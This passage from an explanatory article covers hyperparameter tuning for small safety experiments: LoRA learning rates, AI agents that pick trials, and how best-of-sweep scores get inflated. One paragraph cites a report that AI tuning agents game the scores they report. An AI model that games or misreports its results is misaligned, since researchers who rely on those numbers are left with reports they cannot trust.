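It is less clear whether she must also retune when she changes LoRA's rank. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate changed by a factor of less than two between rank 4 and rank 512. The company attributes this to a standard scaling factor, which divides the product of the added matrices by the rank and so keeps the first updates about the same size across ranks. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* starts from the opposite observation, that the best rate shifts whenever the rank changes, and derives a formula for the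 shift. The findings may differ because the set-ups scale the matrices differently. She can ignore the question if she keeps the rank fixed throughout an experiment.

Borrowed settings can also mislead safety researchers. According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, people who switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA often keep their old learning rate by mistake, which is about ten times too low for LoRA. The two rates that Zhang and colleagues tested differ by the same factor, so a researcher who made this mistake could conclude that fine-tuning is safer than it is.

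Stopping weak trials early also saves computing. In the small plan, the researcher could run all eight learning-rate trials for five minutes, then run the best two in each condition for the remaining fifteen. That takes 100 minutes instead of 160. With LoRA, however, the best learning rate is higher for short runs. One of the two added matrices starts at zero, so the effective learning rate is low at first and grows during training. If the best factor is 15 for very short runs and 10 for long ones, stopping the comparison within 100 steps may lead her to pick a rate about 1.5 times too high.

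### AI agents that choose the next trial

Karpathy joked in 2019 that the best way to explore hyperparameters was to use an intern. A language-model agent can now do much of that job. It reads the logs of the last trial, decides what to change and starts the next one, even overnight, so tuning by judgement no longer takes up the researcher's time.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models on a broader version of this work. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results while a separate coding agent ran them, with a limit of 40 hours on one H100. The eight tasks included fine-tuning models and aligning them against adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts to reach the same scores (95% confidence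 interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, including the GPU, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

Three narrower comparisons test language models against conventional search, and which does better seems to depend on the number of trials. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave each method a starting configuration and five further trials on 30 machine-learning tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting configuration, and 1 means matching the published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.305, while random search scored −0.034 and TPE, a common Bayesian method, scored −0.113.

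That comparison puts random search at a disadvantage, because the score counts only the fifth trial, while anyone using random search would keep the best of the five. Even Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.120 on the four language-model tasks, which are the closest to the researcher's.

Huai and colleagues also tested whether looking at each result helps. When they let one model, Qwen3-32B, see the starting run but hid the metrics and logs of its later trials, its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052. This is some of the more direct evidence for choosing trials one at a time, although it comes from a model and not a person.

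With hundreds of trials, conventional search does better. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, gave each method 24 hours of five-minute runs on a small language model. TPE lowered the loss from about 0.991 to 0.9768, and random search lowered it to 0.9873. An agent based on Qwen3.5-27B, choosing values for the same 14 hyperparameters, reached only 0.9904. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better when it could rewrite the training code, reaching 0.9770, almost level with TPE. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which Opus 4.6 chose about 30% of the trials and a conventional algorithm chose the rest.

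A test in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) falls between these two in length. A language-model tuner reached a loss of 0.9780 on its tenth trial, while TPE's best loss in thirty trials was 0.9808. The test covers only one training set-up, but it fits the pattern. A language model starts with information about which settings usually work, whereas a conventional algorithm has to get that from the trials. For a project with room for only eight or twenty trials, an agent looks like the better choice, especially as Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that Ferreira's and Huai's teams tested.

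Agents improve on existing methods most when they can change more than the hyperparameters. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve on published methods in 20 scientific benchmarks. When it could only run a hyperparameter search, it achieved little of the gain it had made without that restriction, partly because half of the starting points were already tuned. On Mars-Bench, its larger gain came from rewriting the loss. That is useful to someone who wants the best model, but a researcher measuring the effect of a dataset should let the agent change only the nuisance hyperparameters, because rewriting the loss in one condition would spoil the comparison.

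She also can't rely on the agent to judge which differences are real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much repeated runs varied, and later dismissed any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. The models also depended on a clear score. When four of the tasks came without one, Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The researcher can give her agent the validation loss as its score, block its access to the harmful requests, and have it run the starting configuration with three seeds before it changes anything.

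## Overfitting to the results of a sweep

The best validation score in a sweep usually overstates how good that model is. Each score depends on both the quality of the trained model and luck, such as which examples happened to be in the validation set. Picking the highest score favours lucky trials as well as good ones, and the luck doesn't carry over to new data.

### The best of twenty equal trials

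Suppose the researcher trains a probe to tell a model's lies from its true statements. She tries 20 configurations and scores each on 300 validation statements. All 20 have a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300), or about 2.3 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so her best trial will score about 84.3%. She would see a 4.3-point gain from tuning even though the probe had not improved.

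That figure assumes independent errors, as if each trial had its own 300 statements. In a real sweep, all trials are scored on the same 300. If those happen to be easy, every score rises and no trial gains an advantage. Only statements that one trial gets right and another gets wrong can separate them. Two trials with independent errors would differ on 32% of statements (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If they differ on only 10%, the inflation is multiplied by √(10/32), or 0.56, which reduces it to about 2.4 points.

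| Trials | 300 items, independent errors | 300 items, trials differ on 10% | 1,000 items, trials differ on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 points | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 8 | 3.3 points | 1.8 points | 1.0 points |
| 20 | 4.3 points | 2.4 points | 1.3 points |
| 60 | 5.4 points | 3.0 points | 1.6 points |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of trials, so even a short sweep has much of the inflation of a long one. An evaluation cut to 300 examples for speed has nearly twice the inflation of one with 1,000.

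Real models do tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. By the formula above, that much agreement cuts the inflation by more than a third. The models from a random hyperparameter search were also far more alike than expected by chance.

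The inflation does the most harm when it affects only one side of a comparison. Suppose a new method gets 20 trials and the baseline gets one, and all 21 trained models are equally good. Each is equally likely to have the top score, so the new method has a 20/21, or 95%, chance of winning. Scoring all the models on the same validation items makes the new method's lead smaller but doesn't change this probability.

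The same thing can happen with a defence against harmful fine-tuning. If the undefended model complies with 14% of 300 harmful requests, the standard error is 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, a researcher who tries 20 versions of a useless defence and keeps the one with the lowest compliance would report about 10%.

### Inflation in real fine-tuning runs

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this inflation directly. They fine-tuned eight small pretrained language models on MRPC, a task where a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. For each model, they ran 30 searches of 30 random configurations. From each search, they picked one configuration by validation score and one by test score, then compared their test scores.

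Picking by test score raised the reported accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 points, depending on the model, which is about as much as repeated searches varied (a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points). On CIFAR-10, the gain was less than 0.2 points, and 48% of searches showed no gain, nearly always because both rules picked the same trial. On MRPC, only 13% of searches showed no gain. Fregonara and colleagues attribute this to small evaluation sets and noisy fine-tuning; small safety projects usually have both.

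Only two of the eight models, which were closely matched, swapped places in the ranking. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if everyone in a comparison does it, and they encourage researchers to report it openly. This is reassuring for leaderboards, but safety researchers often report a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model answers, and that rate can be inaccurate even if the models are ranked correctly.

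### Overtuning

An inflated score does not by itself mean that the researcher chose the wrong configuration. If luck raised all the scores equally, the best trial would still be the best. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied the more serious case, in which a search moves from a good configuration to a worse one because the worse one has a better validation score. They define overtuning at any point in a search as

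error of the current pick − lowest error of any pick so far

where a pick is a configuration that had the best validation score at some point, and the error is its error on new data.

Suppose the researcher's first probe has a true accuracy of 76%. Her fifth trial has the best validation score so far and a true accuracy of 81%. The twelfth beats it on validation, but its true accuracy is 79%, so the overtuning is 2 points. Schneider and colleagues also calculate relative overtuning, which is overtuning divided by the largest improvement any pick made over the first trial. Here that improvement is 5 points, so the relative overtuning is 0.4. A value above 1 means the search ended with a configuration worse than its first.

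The definition excludes trials that never led on validation, so a sweep with no overtuning may still not have selected its best model. A sweep with some overtuning can be well worth running, as this one was, since 79% is better than 76%.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed published results from seven collections of tuning experiments: FCNet, LCBench, WDTB, TabZilla, TabRepo, PD1 and one they call "reshuffling". Most of these use tabular data, and several include decision-tree methods as well as neural networks. The searches either were random or simulated random search on a grid, and they ranged from about 30 trials to more than 60,000.

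About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1. About 10% ended with a configuration worse than the first one tried.

These percentages exclude the 38.5% of searches in which no pick improved on the first trial by more than 0.001 (a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy). Dividing by such a small improvement would have made the relative measure meaningless. But the excluded searches include those in which the first configuration was the best pick, so any later switch made the result worse. The share of all searches that ended worse than they began could therefore be lower or higher than 10%.

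Overtuning also varied widely between collections. FCNet showed almost none, and LCBench and PD1 showed very little. In TabRepo and the reshuffling data, more than half of the searches showed some overtuning, and more than 15% ended worse than they began.

The reshuffling experiments help explain the difference, because they varied the amount of data and the validation method separately. With 5,000 observations instead of 500, the odds of overtuning were about 47% lower. In five-fold cross-validation, the experimenter divides the data into five parts, trains five times with a different part held out each time, and averages the scores. This lowered the odds by about 25% compared with a single validation set, and repeating it five times with new divisions lowered them by 38%.

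Cross-validation is slow for fine-tuning. A 20-minute trial would take 100 minutes with five folds and more than eight hours with the repeated version. If the researcher has plenty of customer-service conversations, she can instead hold out more of them for validation, which adds only the time to score them.

Her choice of validation loss as the score may also help. In the reshuffling experiments, overtuning was slightly more common in searches that used log loss than in those that used accuracy, but when it occurred, it was less than half as large in relative terms. Log loss, like a language model's validation loss, depends on how confident each prediction is, while accuracy only counts right and wrong answers.

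The 10% figure is not an estimate for fine-tuning language models. PD1 is the collection closest to modern deep learning, but Schneider and colleagues had to leave out its language-modelling and translation tasks because runs were incomplete or test results were missing. The effect of data size probably does carry over to language models, since it follows from the statistics of small samples. A researcher who compares trials on 300 examples can therefore overfit to those examples even when the model is large.

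The risk of overtuning also depends on how much the configurations really differ. In Lee and colleagues' LoRA experiments, the learning rate changed accuracy by several points, so a sweep can easily find the good region despite noise of a point or two. Overtuning is more likely when a researcher then chooses among the nearly equal configurations within that region. A wrong choice there lowers accuracy only slightly, but configurations with similar accuracy can still differ in safety.

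### Thousands of entries, little overfitting

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, provides evidence to the contrary. Competitors submit predictions as often as the rules allow and see their scores on a public part of the test set, but the final ranking uses a private part on which they get no feedback. If they were overfitting to the public part, they would score higher on it than on the private part.

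Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting, even in competitions with tens of thousands of submissions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, which they examined most closely, the average difference between the two scores was within 2 points and about as likely to be negative as positive. Some gaps were larger among the top 10% of submissions, which had the most opportunity to overfit, but the effects were still only about 1 point.

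Five of the 34 competitions had much larger gaps. In all five, the test sets were very small or the organisers had not divided the data randomly. One had a public test set of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, but caution that a reliable recommendation needs broader research.

The main difference from the overtuning study is probably the amount of data. In the smallest reshuffling experiments, a single validation set had 100 observations, while many Kaggle test sets had thousands. A safety evaluation with 300 harmful requests is closer to the reshuffling experiments. But a small public set doesn't always produce a large average gap. Roelofs and colleagues list one competition with only 300 public examples that was not among the five outliers. The average gap also understates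 the inflation a researcher should expect, because it covers every submission and she reports only her best trial.

### When the search space decides the winner

More validation data can't correct a poorly chosen search space. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known comparison of optimizers on an image classifier. When they tuned only the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) beat Adam. When they also tuned epsilon, a small constant in Adam's update rule, the two performed about equally well.

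A significance test would not have revealed the problem. It can show that the best SGD configuration beats the best Adam configuration in a given search space, but it doesn't test configurations outside that space. Lee and colleagues' results could mislead in the same way, because a sweep that stopped at a learning rate of 0.0002 would favour PiSSA, while one that started at 0.00063 would favour plain LoRA.

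Cooper and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a researcher accepts a conclusion only if nobody with a given computing budget could have reached the opposite one by choosing a different search. They prove that a version of random search meets this standard, provided there is a limit on how much the allowed search spaces can differ. In practice they used a looser version. They adjusted the range for epsilon and then ran 200 trials per optimizer. From these results they repeatedly drew small subsets and recorded which conclusion each supported. About 79% of the draws went against the claim that SGD beats Adam. A researcher who required 75% agreement would therefore reject the claim, but at 80% they would conclude nothing.

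Six hundred trials are too many for most small projects, but resampling requires no extra trials. With 20 trials per condition, the researcher can draw ten at random from each, compare the best of each ten, and repeat this a thousand times. If the winner changes often, her conclusion depends on which trials she happened to run. This doesn't test the search range, so she should also explain in her write-up how she chose it.

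### Hand-tuning and uncounted trials

Tuning by hand has the same problem, because the person also keeps the settings with the best score. The best of six equally good trials on 300 items has a score inflated by about 2.9 points if the errors are independent. Hand-tuning may make the problem worse, because each choice depends on earlier scores, including their noise. Fregonara and colleagues used random search and warn that manual tuning could lead to larger gaps than they found.

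According to Mania and colleagues, if someone fixes k trials in advance and scores them on n items, the errors in the scores are at most on the order of √(log k / n). If each trial can depend on earlier results, the error can reach the order of √(k / n), which for 20 trials is about 2.6 times as large, ignoring constants. The known way to produce such a large error is to selectively combine many models, which is not how people usually tune a learning rate. Kaggle competitors also adjust their models in response to their scores, but they overfitted very little when the test sets were large.

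A better objection to hand-tuning is that it often leaves no count of the trials. A sweep's configuration shows how many there were, so a reader can estimate the inflation from a table like the one above. If a paper gives only the final learning rate, such as 0.00005, the reader can't tell whether it took one trial or forty. People also tend to keep tuning until a result looks good, and they may not count abandoned runs as tuning. Recording every run in a tool such as Weights & Biases solves much of this, provided that the researcher doesn't delete the failed runs.

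AI agents that tune models also choose trials by validation score, and they can run many more trials than people can, though their logs make the trials easy to count. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents worked on Kaggle-style tasks. Choosing their final submissions by test score instead of validation score raised the share that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gain comes from picking submissions that were lucky on the test set, since the test score also decided the medals. *AIRA_2* attributes the difference to reuse of the validation set and to agents gaming the scores they report.

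### Remedies and their costs

Google's tuning guide distinguishes three sources of variation in results, and no single remedy deals with all three. Trial variance is the difference between runs with the same hyperparameters and different seeds. Study variance comes from the search, since a second sweep of the same space with different random draws may lead to different settings. Data variance comes from how the experimenter collected the data and split it into training, validation and test sets.

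Giving every method the same tuning budget should come first, because it prevents the most misleading comparisons. With 20-minute runs at $2.50 an hour, giving the baseline 20 trials instead of one costs about $16 more. Both scores will still be too high, but by similar amounts, so most of the inflation cancels in the difference. Less of it cancels if one method's results are noisier, because that method's best trial will benefit more from luck.

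A test set that the researcher uses only once removes the luck of selecting on particular validation items. It needs no extra training, but it uses up data. If she has 600 harmful requests and uses half of them to choose between trials, the standard error of a 14% compliance rate rises from 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points. In her original plan, she chooses by validation loss on customer-service conversations, so she can keep all 600 requests for the final measurement.

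Even with a fresh test set, the researcher can't tell whether the chosen run had a lucky seed. Google suggests running the best trial several times to measure trial variance, and warns that this variance alone can produce statistically significant differences between models with identical hyperparameters. She should report the average of the new runs and leave out the one that won the sweep. If she averages the winner with two new runs, a third of its luck stays in the result. Running three new seeds in each of two conditions takes two GPU-hours and costs $5. Measuring study variance means repeating the whole sweep, so the resampling check is more realistic for her.

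Choosing settings by a measure other than the one being reported also reduces the bias, and it takes no extra compute. If a researcher picks the learning rate by validation loss and reports compliance, luck on particular harmful requests can't affect her choice. Some bias may remain if the same seed lowers both numbers.

But the choice of measure can change the result. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that validation perplexity, which is based on the loss, tends to select an earlier point in training than validation accuracy does. The models chosen by accuracy did well on familiar kinds of problems but tended to do poorly on unfamiliar ones. This is another reason to choose the selection rule in advance.

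A test of a defence is an exception, because she is deliberately looking for the learning rate that produces the most compliance. The highest of several noisy compliance measurements is too high on average. If the true compliance rate is 2% at all six learning rates, the highest of six measurements on 300 requests will be about 3%. She can correct this by retraining at the worst learning rate with new seeds and measuring compliance on unused requests.

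Finally, she can report the whole sweep, including the search space, the number of trials, any tuning by hand and the result of every trial. The main drawback is the time needed to run the harmful requests through each model. Readers can then see whether learning rates near the chosen one gave similar results or much lower ones, in which case the high result is more likely to be luck.
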